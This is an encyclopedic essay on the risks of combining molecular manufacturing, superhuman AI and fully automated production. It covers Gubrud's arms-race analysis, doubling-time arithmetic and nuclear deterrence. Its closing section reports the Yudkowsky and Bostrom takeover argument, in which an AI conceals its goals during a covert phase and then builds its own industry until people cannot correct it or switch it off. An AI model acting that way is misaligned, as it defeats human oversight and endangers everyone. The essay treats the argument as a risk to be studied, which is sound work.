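# Nanotechnology, Superhuman AI and Fully Automated Production: The Risks of Their Combination

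## The three technologies and how each speeds the others

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making products by guiding reactive molecules so that they bond at chosen places. Since the 1980s, a fairly small group of engineers, physicists and economists has asked what would happen if it arrived together with artificial intelligence (AI) that can do the work of a human mind and production that runs without people. Progress in any of the three would probably speed up the others, and whoever controlled the combination might be able to make goods or weapons in enormous quantities very quickly. AI and automated factories already exist in partial forms, but molecular manufacturing does not, and whether it is possible remains an open question.

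### Building with single molecules

When a chemist mixes two solutions, heat makes the molecules collide at every angle, and some collisions happen to have the right orientation and enough energy for a reaction. In mechanosynthesis, a machine would hold a molecule, move it to one spot on a workpiece and push it into place, so that the tool's position determines where a bond forms or breaks. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the idea in *Molecular engineering* (1981), which Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, credit with introducing the concept. Drexler observed that enzymes already hold their reactants in favourable positions. He argued that a machine doing the same could select a single bond in a large molecule by its location alone, whereas a chemist needs an indirect strategy.

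The scanning probe microscope is a rough example that exists in laboratories. Its tip is sharp enough to push single molecules around on a surface. *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* describes structures built this way, with the flat surface helping to line up the pieces. But the microscope is vastly larger than anything it builds, and it cannot build another microscope.

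An assembler is a proposed molecule-sized machine that would do mechanosynthesis under the control of a program. It might also build more assemblers, but the definition in *A molecular assembler that produces polymers*, a chemistry paper, covers only the precise positioning of reactive molecules. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* uses a potato to explain the attraction of copying. A potato contains tens of thousands of genes and proteins and intricate molecular machinery, yet it costs next to nothing because potatoes grow more potatoes from soil, water, air and sunlight. A programmable device that could copy itself ought to be cheap for the same reason. The comparison is much weaker evidence that such a device is feasible, because a potato can't be programmed to make anything else.

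A nanofactory would be a fixed installation in which great numbers of molecular machines join small parts into larger ones until they have made an object of ordinary size. That object could be another nanofactory. According to a summary by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation, Drexler claims that nanofactories could produce very stiff materials and very powerful computers, quickly assemble large objects from raw materials, and double a stock of capital in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). The foundation's staff added that they did not fully understand the significance or even the meaning of many of these proposals.

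Drexler based his case that this is possible on living cells, which contain struts, pumps and rotary motors. They also contain ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions and can assemble themselves from more than 50 separate protein molecules. He proposed that engineers learn to design new proteins and make simple machines out of them. These machines would need water and moderate temperatures, as cells do, but engineers could use them to build a second generation from compact, densely bonded material that could work at low pressure and extreme temperatures. He wrote that a critic must therefore deny that protein design will ever work, that proteins can form complex machines, or that protein machines can build the second generation.

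Laboratories can now design proteins, but no one has built the second generation of nanotechnology. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (Bradford, Hutchings and colleagues, 2026) reviews the software that laboratories use to design proteins and fold DNA into chosen shapes. It also reports "little success" over the decades in producing working nanomachines of the kind Drexler first had in mind. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) states that molecular manufacturing does not exist and may not be feasible. Since there are no assemblers or nanofactories, every figure for their speed or output is a calculation or a guess.

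None of this describes the nanotechnology on sale today. The Japanese scientist Norio Taniguchi introduced the word in 1974, and companies now apply it to fine powders and coatings, among many other things. One common way to produce nano-sized particles, according to *The History of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*, is to break down a larger piece of material. A manufacturer who does this handles atoms in bulk and accepts an average result. The powder may be useful or toxic, but it contains no tools and cannot copy itself.

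### Machines in place of people

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, defined human-level AI by what people could use it for, which avoided the questions about consciousness that easily sidetrack such definitions. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) describes systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that now requires a human mind. They need not resemble a brain or be conscious. Gubrud's examples of their uses are running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. A program that surpassed every mathematician but could not run a mine would not meet this definition.

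Superhuman AI clearly exceeds the best people at such work in quality, speed or the number of copies running. Gubrud thought that reproducing human intelligence would probably be enough to reach that level. A machine does not tire, it can have direct access to databases and calculating hardware, and its owners can copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling.

Gubrud calls the industrial result superautomation. He never defines the term, but the context makes it fairly clear that he means AI replacing people at every stage, from mining to design. A car plant full of robots falls far short of this because it still depends on miners, maintenance crews and engineers, many of them in other companies. Gubrud believed that people limit what industry and armies can do more than materials or technology do, because people slack off, make mistakes and eventually go home. Without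 them, output would depend on matter, energy and the speed of the machines.

### The three links

AI could design molecular machines. Gubrud expected these to be the most complicated electromechanical systems ever, and thought that human-level AI could speed their development enormously. Protein design gives this idea some support. A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 main kinds, so a chain 1,000 units long has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. Even if only one sequence in 10⁷⁰⁰ folds into a predictable shape, as Drexler allowed, there would be 10⁶⁰⁰ usable chains, far more than engineers could want. The difficulty would be finding them. Programs that learn from large collections of known molecules help with this kind of search, and Bradford and colleagues include AI-based tools in their review. But this evidence comes from soft biological molecules in water. No comparable collection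 of working mechanosynthesis machines exists for a program to learn from, and somebody would still have to build and test its designs.

Molecular manufacturing, in turn, could supply far more computing power. Drexler assumed that a cube 0.1 micrometres on a side, holding about 10⁸ well-placed atoms, could store a bit or perform a logic operation and also pass signals to neighbouring cubes. A cubic centimetre has room for 10¹⁵ such cubes, a figure he thought conservative. Gubrud inferred that assemblers could suddenly raise machine intelligence well beyond the human level.

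This link looks less important now than it did around 2000. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had long expected improvement in conventional chips to run into physical limits in about 2010. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) changed his mind because he thought circuits made of individual molecules would take over. Chipmakers instead kept printing circuits with light, and AI has advanced a long way on those chips. Molecular manufacturing might still make computers much denser and cheaper.

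Most of the worry about speed comes from automation, because it makes self-replication possible. Gubrud pointed out that a fully automated production system is by definition potentially self-replicating. If no stage of production needs a person, then neither does making production equipment, so the system can in principle copy itself. Drexler had made the same point in 1981. He asked "What use is there for hands?" in production at the molecular scale, and concluded that labour costs could approach zero, including the labour cost of making more production equipment.

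Self-copying is hard to achieve in practice. To copy itself without help, a system would need complete closure, meaning that it makes all of its own parts, materials and energy equipment. A factory that makes everything except its computer chips stops growing when the chips run out. This link does not depend on molecular manufacturing. Gubrud expected ordinary industry, once fully automated, to copy itself too, only much more slowly.

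### The arithmetic of copying

How much more slowly matters a great deal, because copying compounds. Call the time that a production system needs to make a second system equal to itself its doubling time, T. If every copy sets to work at once on further copies, a starting mass m grows after a time t to

M = m × 2^(t/T)

Thirty doublings multiply mass by about 1.07 billion, so they would turn one kilogram of such machinery into just over a million tonnes. This would take 7.5 hours if the mass doubled every 15 minutes, or 30 years if it doubled every year.

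The starting mass matters little compared with the doubling time. Starting with a tonne instead of a kilogram saves only ten doublings, which take two and a half hours in the fast case and ten years in the slow one. Exponential growth is also easy to overlook until late. After twenty of the thirty doublings, the total is roughly a thousand tonnes, or 0.1 per cent of the final mass, and the last doubling adds half of the final mass.

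The 15-minute figure comes from Gubrud, who gave it as the low end of what a "typical conceptual picture" of molecular manufacturing allows. No one has measured such a time. Gubrud expected early systems to be slower and to need special feedstocks and a controlled environment, such as vats of fluid. The formula also assumes that T stays constant, that all output goes into more copies, and that matter and energy never run short. The last assumption must eventually fail on a finite planet. Even with these caveats, the danger depends mostly on T, and plausible values of T range from minutes to years.

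### How the idea took shape, 1981 to 2000

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in a 1959 lecture that machines might build smaller machines, which would build still smaller ones, down towards the molecular level. In 1981 Drexler proposed the reverse, starting with the molecules of life and building up. His 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, brought the idea to general readers. Its opening pages discuss nanotechnology alongside AI, comparing nanotechnology with the coming of metals, cement and electricity, and AI with the invention of language and writing. The book also has a long part on dangers.

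Others had already combined molecular manufacturing, AI and full automation, but in 1997 Gubrud put them into a single argument about war, in which rivals of roughly equal strength would feel pressed to arm first. In his abstract for a poster at the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, he told an audience that took assemblers seriously that "no one is even close" to building one. He thought the worst case for a runaway arms race was perhaps molecular manufacturing and advanced AI arriving at the same time.

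The paper may also contain the first use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term, writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that his former employee Shane Legg suggested it in about 2002 as the title for a book. Some years later, someone pointed him to Gubrud's paper. Goertzel knows of no earlier use and asks readers to tell him if they find one.

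Economists had a version of the argument as well. On 30 September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson announced a growth model to a mailing list; Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, said that machines able to substitute for human labour could raise growth rates tenfold or more. A later version of the paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, shows where the number comes from. In the simplest case the growth rate g of the economy is

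g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth of general technology (1% a year), h is the growth of the human population (1.5%), and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35%, so that their price halves every two years). The weights α, β and γ measure how strongly output responds to labour, to ordinary capital such as factories, and to computers. Hanson set them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, which gives growth of 4.3% a year and an economy that doubles every 16 years. If machines do all the work that people do, labour's weight moves to computers, so α falls to zero and γ rises to 0.27. Annual growth, g, then jumps to 45%, and the economy doubles every 18 months. If people keep some jobs, with a weight of 0.05, doubling takes 27 months.

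The jump happens because an economy can then build labour, which previously grew only as fast as the population. Hanson called his estimates conservative because technology in the basic model does not improve any faster as the economy grows. But the model also assumes that new capital is ready for use instantly and never wears out, which makes growth faster. He also cited a projection from historical trends, with large uncertainties, whose median date for the move to a doubling time of one to two years was around 2025. The world economy has not made that move. His doubling time is the time it takes the value of output to double, which can happen without the economy building a second copy of its factories.

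Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became well known for his warnings about AI, replied the next day in *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 1998). He set aside his own objections and pointed Hanson to Gubrud, whose assumptions he considered essentially the same. "The flip side of rapid progress is incredibly destructive wars," he wrote. He did not think Hanson's scenario was probable, but he expected that if it happened, a significant fraction of mankind would probably die violently. He asserted this more than he argued for it, but he found a real gap in Hanson's model, which includes wages, capital and computers but no governments or armies.

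The idea reached a mass audience in April 2000, when Joy published his essay in *Wired*. His three technologies were genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and he was alarmed that the products of all three could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once—but one bot can become many," he wrote. Unlike Gubrud, who had worried about governments, Joy worried about accidents, including the "gray goo" of free-living replicators that Drexler had described, and about individuals and small groups, who might need only knowledge to do enormous harm. He also thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2020.

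People who have thought about the combination since then hold roughly five views. Some agree with Gubrud that the main danger is an arms race between states. Others fear that a superhuman AI could use these technologies to build its own means of power and no longer need people. A third group thinks automated industry is dangerous enough with ordinary machines, even if nobody ever builds an assembler. A fourth group disagrees with all of these and argues that greater productive capacity can lower the danger. Finally, sceptics doubt that molecular manufacturing will ever work. If they are right, only the arguments that don't depend on it still apply.

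## The view that the main danger is an arms race between states

When Gubrud presented *Nanotechnology and International Security* in 1997, American military planners were confident. The United States and its allies had beaten Iraq in 1991 with guided weapons, night vision and satellite reconnaissance, and in a 1996 pamphlet, *Joint Vision 2010*, the Pentagon promised "Full Spectrum Dominance" in future wars. Gubrud dismissed this as a fantasy in which the enemy never has the same weapons. Iraq had older technology, few resources of its own and no allies, so its defeat showed little about how a war between equals would go. He concluded that two roughly equal powers could not keep an armed peace for long if both could make arms with self-copying machinery, fully automated factories, or both.

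Gubrud relied on two tests from Cold War strategy. A confrontation has arms-race stability if no rival gains much by building up faster than the others, and crisis stability if no rival gains much by striking first. It can have one without the other. Two countries might build up missiles quickly and still have no reason to fire them, because either could retaliate after absorbing an attack. He argued that self-copying production would destroy arms-race stability almost automatically, and that the resulting forces would then destroy crisis stability too.

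The idea of such a race predates Gubrud. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a 1991 book that Drexler co-wrote, contains a scenario in which Japan leads, Europe follows with some hostility and the United States comes from behind. In it, strategists play nanotechnology war games and "come away shaken". Gubrud added an explanation of the mechanism. His emphasis on deliberate use persists in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (Phoenix and Treder, 2008), which traces the danger mainly to finished products, including sophisticated weapons, and only secondarily to the accidental release of materials.

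### Why a build-up would begin

A government that wants a larger army normally has to give up the other work its soldiers and munitions workers could be doing. Self-copying machinery would remove most of this trade-off, leaving matter and energy as the limits. Gubrud thought that most countries have enough of both for an arsenal many times larger than any that has ever existed. A country's military potential would then depend first on its place in the technology race and second on its natural resources.

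This opens a gap between the weapons each rival has and what it could cheaply build. Gubrud thought it very unlikely that a gap of several orders of magnitude would last. The first increases in weapons might be slow and cautious, but other countries would notice and respond. This can happen even if nobody wants a war, because each government only has to doubt that its neighbour will keep holding back when doing so saves so little money.

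Gubrud's own account of nuclear weapons gives a reason to doubt this step. He estimated that the superpowers could have raised warhead production severalfold during the Cold War without intolerable strain, and he observed that in 1997 none of the five declared nuclear powers was building anywhere near its potential. Large gaps between actual and possible arsenals have therefore lasted for decades, because extra warheads added almost no advantage once each side could destroy the other. A gap is dangerous only if the extra weapons would give their owner an advantage, and Gubrud needed a separate argument to show that they would.

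Gubrud also drew on the nuclear arms race, especially the years between the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. People foresaw the danger of nuclear war, yet distrust, arrogance and fast technical progress still led both sides to build thousands of missiles that could reach their targets within minutes. He considered the Cuban crisis the peak of a longer one, which began when ballistic missiles cut warning times so far that a bomber force might never leave the ground. Over the next three decades both sides built many more missiles, but the basic situation changed less. On this reading, the worst period comes when a weapon is new and neither side knows what the other can do with it. Molecular manufacturing might bring several such periods in quick succession.

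### The cost of a late start

Suppose that two rivals begin with the same mass m of self-copying machinery and the same doubling time T, but one of them starts later by a delay d. At time t the leader has m × 2^(t/T) and the latecomer has m × 2^((t − d)/T). Dividing the first by the second gives

force ratio = 2^(d/T)

Both m and t drop out, so the ratio stays the same as long as both sides keep growing, and a latecomer that grows at the same rate as the leader never catches up. Gubrud likewise wrote that each lost generation of replicators means roughly a two-to-one disadvantage. He thought that even a few-to-one advantage might be enough to assure success in a surprise attack, so the last column below shows the delay that would give a rival a three-to-one lead.

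| Doubling time | An hour late | A day late | A month late | Delay that gives a rival 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | beyond any resource limit | beyond any resource limit | 24 minutes |
| 1 day | 1.03 to 1 | 2 to 1 | beyond any resource limit | 38 hours |
| 1 month | 1.001 to 1 | 1.02 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 7 weeks |
| 1 year | 1.0001 to 1 | 1.002 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 | 19 months |

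If the doubling time is 15 minutes, a government that hears of a rival's build-up has less time to respond than it would need to assemble a cabinet, so it would have to start first or let a machine decide. If the doubling time is a year, a month's delay gives the rival a 6 per cent lead, and the government has more than a year and a half to check its intelligence, complain, negotiate and start building before it falls behind by three to one. The pressure to move first therefore comes much more from the doubling time than from self-copying itself.

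The industrial lead that makes today's great powers feel fairly safe would also protect them much less if copying were fast than if it were slow. A country that starts with four times as much machinery as its rival can begin copying two doublings late and still draw level. That margin is two years if machinery doubles annually, but only half an hour if it doubles every 15 minutes.

The formula applies only while both sides are still growing. If they have equal matter and energy available, the leader reaches the limit first and stops, and the latecomer reaches it after its original delay d. A 16-to-1 advantage from an hour's head start would thus vanish within about an hour after the leader ran out of resources. A leader who wanted to exploit the advantage would have to attack before then. Gubrud described a version of this problem in which a country with inferior technology or resources starts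 early and in secret, its enemies find out, and it feels compelled to use its lead before losing it.

A country also has to choose between putting all its output into more production machinery, which leaves it with no weapons to fire, and switching to weapons, which stops its growth. Gubrud describes a quick switch, in which primary systems multiply, build secondary production systems and then turn out finished products. Each stage would take minutes to hours, so the whole build-up might take as little as a day.

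The physicist Jürgen Altmann, in *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), called the problem "early-advantage instability", which he credited to Gubrud. But he did not find a build-up within hours or days plausible when molecular manufacturing first arrives. He expected a complicated period of learning and improvement, with very fast growth conceivable only later, once the technology was in wide use. He thought a military effort might still achieve fast growth in some kinds of weapon in the early period. He also pointed out that traditional designs need steel, aluminium, titanium and copper, which someone would have to bring to the factory. Machines made of carbon, oxygen, silicon and other light elements could use local materials almost anywhere, which would favour small weapons over large ones.

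Vandermolen, an American naval intelligence officer, predicted a slower build-up than Gubrud did in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* (2006). He thought that it might take weeks or months, and that rapid arms races could break out regularly around the world. He assumed machines that copy themselves only with extensive outside help. Governments would still have very little time. If thirty doublings took two months, each would take two days, and a rival that started a week late would be outnumbered about 11 to 1. Altmann's learning period matters more for the argument, because during it a government could see the technology coming and still have time to talk.

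### Why mixed forces reward the first strike

A large imbalance invites attack, but Gubrud thought the situation would be unstable even if both sides had equal technology and resources. His best example is the open sea, where a missile submarine could hide during the Cold War and retaliate after its home country had been destroyed, which made a surprise attack pointless. Enormous numbers of tiny sensors would make it impossible to hide anything as large as a submarine. Armed devices would accompany the sensors, and since nobody owns the high seas, both sides' devices would end up spread through the same water.

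Each fleet could then attempt a coordinated ambush. The attacker sends an encrypted order shortly beforehand, and all its devices strike their nearest opponents at the same moment. The targets may have instructions to shoot back automatically, but a warning can travel no faster than light, and processing and relaying it take more time. The delay would probably be much longer under water, because radio hardly penetrates seawater and sound travels only about 1.5 kilometres a second. Such delays hurt the victim more than the attacker, who can set the time of the strike in advance.

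The danger grows with the number of weapons. In a fixed volume of water, the average distance between neighbouring weapons falls with the cube root of their number, so it halves when both fleets grow eightfold. As the distance shrinks, a strike takes less time and surprise becomes a greater advantage, so an arms race that began over numbers would steadily increase the reward for shooting first.

Gubrud believed that the same reasoning applied even more strongly to near-Earth orbit, where some weapons might strike at or near the speed of light. Altmann, however, noted that sunlight is the only resource available in orbit, so machines there could multiply only by dismantling other satellites or by using material from the Moon or asteroids. He also doubted that extremely small satellites would be useful, because a satellite has to expel matter to change course. Forces in orbit could therefore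 grow only as fast as launches from Earth allowed.

On land, the forces would mostly stay on their own side of a border. Very fast missiles near the frontier could deliver a terrible blow in the first minutes of a war, but the distance to an enemy's strongholds would not keep shrinking as the forces grew. Gubrud also considered machines burrowing under a border to blow up an enemy "like Guy Fawkes", but thought underground defences could probably detect them.

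Altmann was more worried that a country might hide small weapons inside its rival's important installations during peacetime, ready to act at any moment. The rival would have every reason to do the same. If a self-copying weapon can start from a single specimen, then finding one, or mistakenly believing one has been found, could set off a very large response. Swarms might also blind a warship or jam its rudder, but small devices can carry little. Altmann noted that destroying a ship or a bunker would still take tens or hundreds of kilograms of explosive, or a heavy projectile, so large carriers would not disappear.

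Much of this depends on the rivals letting their forces mix. They could agree to divide the sea and orbit between them, or to keep their weapons apart, and Gubrud treated the lack of such a division as a condition of the danger. Such a treaty would raise the question of whether anyone could check compliance. An ambush would also have to succeed almost everywhere at once, against machines the attacker has never fought. Gubrud replied that a side that doubted its chances would still know that waiting might make them worse.

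### The same dilemma with AI alone

The argument so far has relied on assemblers, but Gubrud's most interesting claim for readers today is that information technology alone "may lead to essentially the same dilemmas" even if assemblers prove unworkable or very hard to develop.

Gubrud argued that human fatigue and error slowed weapons development even during the Cold War, and that people resist "being herded into senseless wars or burdened with futile arms races". Human labour therefore slows a build-up both because it is limited and because people may refuse to supply it. A government with human-level AI in its mines, factories, laboratories and headquarters would escape both limits. Gubrud expected this to produce a war machine that leaders could order into action "without delay or resistance".

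The loss of human resistance to war may matter more than the loss of fatigue. An unpopular war usually becomes harder to fight as soldiers desert, workers strike and voters object to the deaths. Machines don't desert, and fewer citizens would have relatives at the front. Delay has also helped to avoid war. Gubrud recalled that Kennedy's top military advisers recommended an immediate assault on Cuba in 1962, and he believed that taking their advice would probably have led to nuclear war. With automation, a president could still reject such advice, but shorter warning times would leave less time to consider it.

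The cost-of-delay formula suggests that "essentially the same dilemmas" is too strong. Gubrud expected fully automated factories to copy themselves comparatively slowly. If they doubled once a year, a government that waited a month would fall 6 per cent behind, which would hardly justify a desperate attack. Arms would still be cheap and the human restraints would still be gone, but rivals would have months or years to respond, as in past rearmaments.

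Software is an exception because copying a trained program takes very little time if there are computers to run it on. A state could therefore expand its weapons research much faster than its factories. Altmann expected surprises at any time if superhuman AI designed, tested and introduced new weapons. The formula measures only quantity, so it does not account for a new kind of weapon. With AI alone, the pressure to attack early would therefore come mainly from fear of what the rival's laboratories might produce next, and a lead in research is much harder to estimate than the number of factories.

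Current military AI gives the argument some support, though less than the phrase "AI arms race" implies. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the defence analyst Paul Scharre said that warfare will probably move towards swarms of networked autonomous drones in the air, on land, at sea and under water over the next several decades. Such swarms would be fairly close to the mixed forces Gubrud describes, and building them would not require assemblers. But Scharre disputes that states are in a spending race over AI, which accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He sees an "adoption competition" in which the advantage goes to the military whose culture lets it use the technology well.

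If Scharre is right, a state could be a year ahead in production speed and software quality and still gain little, because its officers don't trust the machines or don't know what to do with them. A defender of Gubrud can reply that superautomation would remove the officers and clerks whose habits cause the delay. That reply works once superautomation is complete, but not for the years before, since an organisation that is slow to adopt AI will also be slow to automate itself. The budget figure is less conclusive, because spending on AI could remain small while its effects grew large, especially if its only appeal is that it is cheap.

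Recent writing on AI and deterrence helps only indirectly, because much of it deals with machines that already exist. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, for example, mentions the prospect of superintelligent AI and then sets it aside, though it adds that many of its propositions could also apply to the next generation of systems. They may, but Gubrud's claim concerns an economy and an army that run without people, and no existing system is close enough to that to test the claim.

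### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

One objection to this view is that nuclear weapons already prevent wars between great powers and would continue to do so. A country with a thousand times more drones than its enemy could still lose its cities to nuclear retaliation. Gubrud took this seriously and described several ways advanced molecular manufacturing might weaken that threat.

The first is civil defence. No material structure survives inside a nuclear fireball, but machinery built by assemblers could dig deep shelters with their own air and water. There could be enough for a whole population, spread too widely to offer obvious targets. A transport system might evacuate the cities in a few hours. Gubrud thought self-copying machines might complete the construction in days.

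Missile defence would also improve. It has always been difficult because even one warhead getting through does unacceptable damage, and an attacker can set warheads to explode when intercepted, opening a gap in the defence. Cheap interceptors in almost any number could at least thin out a limited attack. Sabotage devices the size of small insects might also enter an enemy's territory and disable its weapons at a chosen moment. Governments have traditionally tolerated spying in peacetime, so the victim might not recognise the intrusion as an attack until it could no longer retaliate.

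Gubrud also gave a good reason to doubt this argument, which is that nuclear arsenals could grow too. By his count, the world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945. He believed that any of the larger nuclear powers, including China and India, could reach tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade with conventional technology, and that the United States could reach hundreds of thousands. He found it easy to imagine "a swift buildup to warhead counts in the millions" with advanced nanotechnology. Nanoscale machines are also likely to be especially sensitive to radiation, and states might build weapons designed to contaminate whole regions with radiation.

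The number of warheads matters because a defence that stops 99.9 per cent of them would let through, on average, one of a thousand but a thousand of a million. Shelters would do little to protect what a country has above ground. Altmann doubted that either the shelters or the massed interceptors were plausible, and he expected nuclear states to respond by making more warheads and dispersing them. He thought this growth would take years. Automated machines could mine uranium, enrich it and run reactors, but plutonium might still need casting in hot ovens.

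Covert sabotage is harder to dismiss, because a larger arsenal does not help if tiny machines can disable any weapon they reach. Altmann added that swarms might trap submarine-launched missiles by blocking their hatches. But the attacker would have to reach nearly every warhead on land and at sea, keep the operation secret, and rely on a plan it could never rehearse against the real target. A few surviving missiles would make the attack a disaster for the attacking country.

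Gubrud's conclusion that "deterrence will become obsolete" goes beyond what his scenarios support. As he admitted, they all assume that one side has advanced while the other has not. It is more defensible to say that deterrence would survive but become more fragile. States that fear losing their weapons to a surprise attack have a motive to use them early, and Altmann thought this would raise the chance of an unintended nuclear war. Gubrud also imagined a commander who reasons that fighting could stay limited to the sea and space, where no cities would burn and no one would have to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence gives weaker protection against a war that both sides expect to keep limited.

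Gubrud called nuclear disarmament an urgent priority, although he had argued that nuclear weapons might stabilize a confrontation. These positions are in tension, because a nuclear power that accepted his analysis of surprise attack might well decide to keep its arsenal. Gubrud himself made this point about countries that were behind in the technology race.

### Whether the rivals would be equal

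Gubrud's argument is about states that are roughly equal, and he gave reasons to expect such equality. Research on molecular machines is international. He thought a real race would start only when assemblers seemed achievable with perhaps five years of effort, and that gaining even a few years on one's closest rivals would be extremely expensive. Countries that could not afford a Manhattan Project might therefore develop assemblers not long after those that could. In the meantime, nuclear weapons would protect the latecomers, and democratic leaders would probably recoil from an unprovoked attack on a large country, even one without nuclear weapons.

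But a seemingly small lead in technology may produce a huge lead in weapons. If machinery doubles every 15 minutes, a country that gets it one year early has time for about 35,000 doublings. It would hit its resource limits within days and have the rest of the year to decide how to deal with other countries. The short doubling times that make a late start so dangerous therefore also make it unlikely that rivals would be equally matched, unless they get the technology within days of each other.

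Gubrud could reply that early systems would be slow and need special materials, and that nuclear deterrence would hold while they matured. That reply requires deterrence to work while one country is ahead and then fail after the others have caught up. This is possible, since mature machines would threaten nuclear arsenals more than crude ones, but it depends on particular timing. Vandermolen instead thought that a state with molecular manufacturing could "promptly and easily overwhelm" any enemy without it, and he made no exception for enemies with nuclear weapons.

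Treder and Phoenix's conference abstract, *Small Machines, Big Choices*, also lists a fast-moving arms race leading to global war among the dangers. They consider the time needed to develop molecular manufacturing to the point where it can spread exponentially a major variable. This differs from the doubling time, and the two could have opposite effects. Development might take decades, giving many countries time to reach that point, even if copying beyond it took hours. Gubrud's world of equals would be more likely if development were slow, and Vandermolen's single winner if there were a sudden breakthrough.

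Gubrud considered it implausible that any country would ever get far enough ahead to disarm the rest, but he thought rivals' fear of such a lead was the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. That fear can start the race in research laboratories, years before anyone has a machine that copies itself. Altmann extended the point to allies, who might not trust one another with even a temporary lead because its consequences could be so great. Trade might also do less to restrain countries if they made most goods at home. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, warns of a "perilously unstable new arms race" under those conditions.

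Equal stockpiles arguably had a calming effect in the Cold War, and Vandermolen wrote in an endnote that rapid arms races might also stabilise some situations if rivals built only conventional weapons and each matched the other's stock. But he called it "naive at best" to depend on this. The formula partly supports him. Two countries that start together and copy at the same rate stay equal, but if one has a doubling time of 15 minutes and the other of 18, the faster one is about a hundred times stronger after ten hours. With doubling times of 12 and 14.4 months, which have the same ratio, the faster side would need ten years to get three times ahead. Matching a rival is therefore a reasonable policy only when there is time to see the difference and correct it.

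Vandermolen and Altmann also questioned whether states would be the only participants. Vandermolen shared Joy's worry that individuals might use desktop manufacturing to make weapons of mass destruction, much as hackers now write viruses. Altmann noted that exporting one copy of a self-copying weapon would be enough to create billions. Gubrud dismissed one popular example, a germ that kills people with certain genes, because it would be useless against an enemy whose war machine doesn't depend on people. "It is easy to kill," he wrote; the hard part is to kill with impunity when the enemy is numerous and well armed. This objection applies to an attacker who wants to win a war but not to someone who only wants to kill, and neither deterrence nor a balance of forces would do much to stop such a person.

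Gubrud mostly wrote as though automated armies would obey the states that owned them. He knew of the argument that machines would escape human control, but he was more frightened by a superior technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself". Altmann imagined an AI clever enough to outwit an entire opposing army and asked why it should keep taking orders from its own side.

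## The view that a superhuman AI could build its own means of power

Altmann's question about obedience is central for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a superhuman AI would be dangerous even if no countries were hostile to each other. In 1998 he answered Hanson's growth model with a warning about wars. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he argued that a superhuman AI could get its own physical means, perhaps within a week, and would then no longer need people.

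The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a similar argument at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his version, the AI hides its goals during a covert phase, while people could still stop it, and an open phase begins once it no longer needs to hide. Yudkowsky put his case more bluntly in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

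### The argument step by step

Put together, these works contain an argument with six premises:

1. Someone builds an AI far better than people at designing things and making plans.
2. Its aims differ from ours.
3. It has access to someone who will make physical things for it.
4. An early product can make more products, including copies of itself.
5. The resulting industry grows until the AI no longer needs human workers, power stations or chip factories.
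6. People can then no longer correct the AI or switch it off.

If all six are true, what happens to people depends on whether the AI's aims leave room for them. Yudkowsky expects that its aims would not, even if it hated no one, because people are made of atoms it could use for something else and because they might try to stop it.

He uses "intelligence" to mean much more than skill at mathematics. He wrote that the word makes people think of Einstein when they should think of humans compared with mice, a scale on which the gap between the least and most gifted people is tiny. Intelligence produced both guns and money, even though it may seem no match for either. Humans came to dominate animals with claws and armour despite starting with almost none of their own.

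Yudkowsky also expected such a mind to be fast. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, roughly half a millionth of the speed of light. He inferred that physics allows a brain of the same size and temperature as ours to work a million times faster. Such a brain could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years' thinking in eight and a half hours. But thinking faster does not necessarily mean thinking better, and the chapter quotes the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever have a human insight.

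An AI might reach a superhuman level suddenly if it could improve its own design. Yudkowsky compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in 1942. Each generation of neutrons in it was 1.0006 times as large as the one before, and about 1,200 generations passed every two minutes, so the reaction's intensity doubled in that time. With a factor just below 1, such as 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. The physicists had needed years to build the reactor, but once it passed the threshold, the reaction grew within minutes. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to slightly more than one further improvement, its ability might climb in a similar way. The comparison shows why slow research doesn't guarantee slow progress later. It doesn't show that AI would pass such a threshold, since improvements might get harder to find as the easy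 ones run out.

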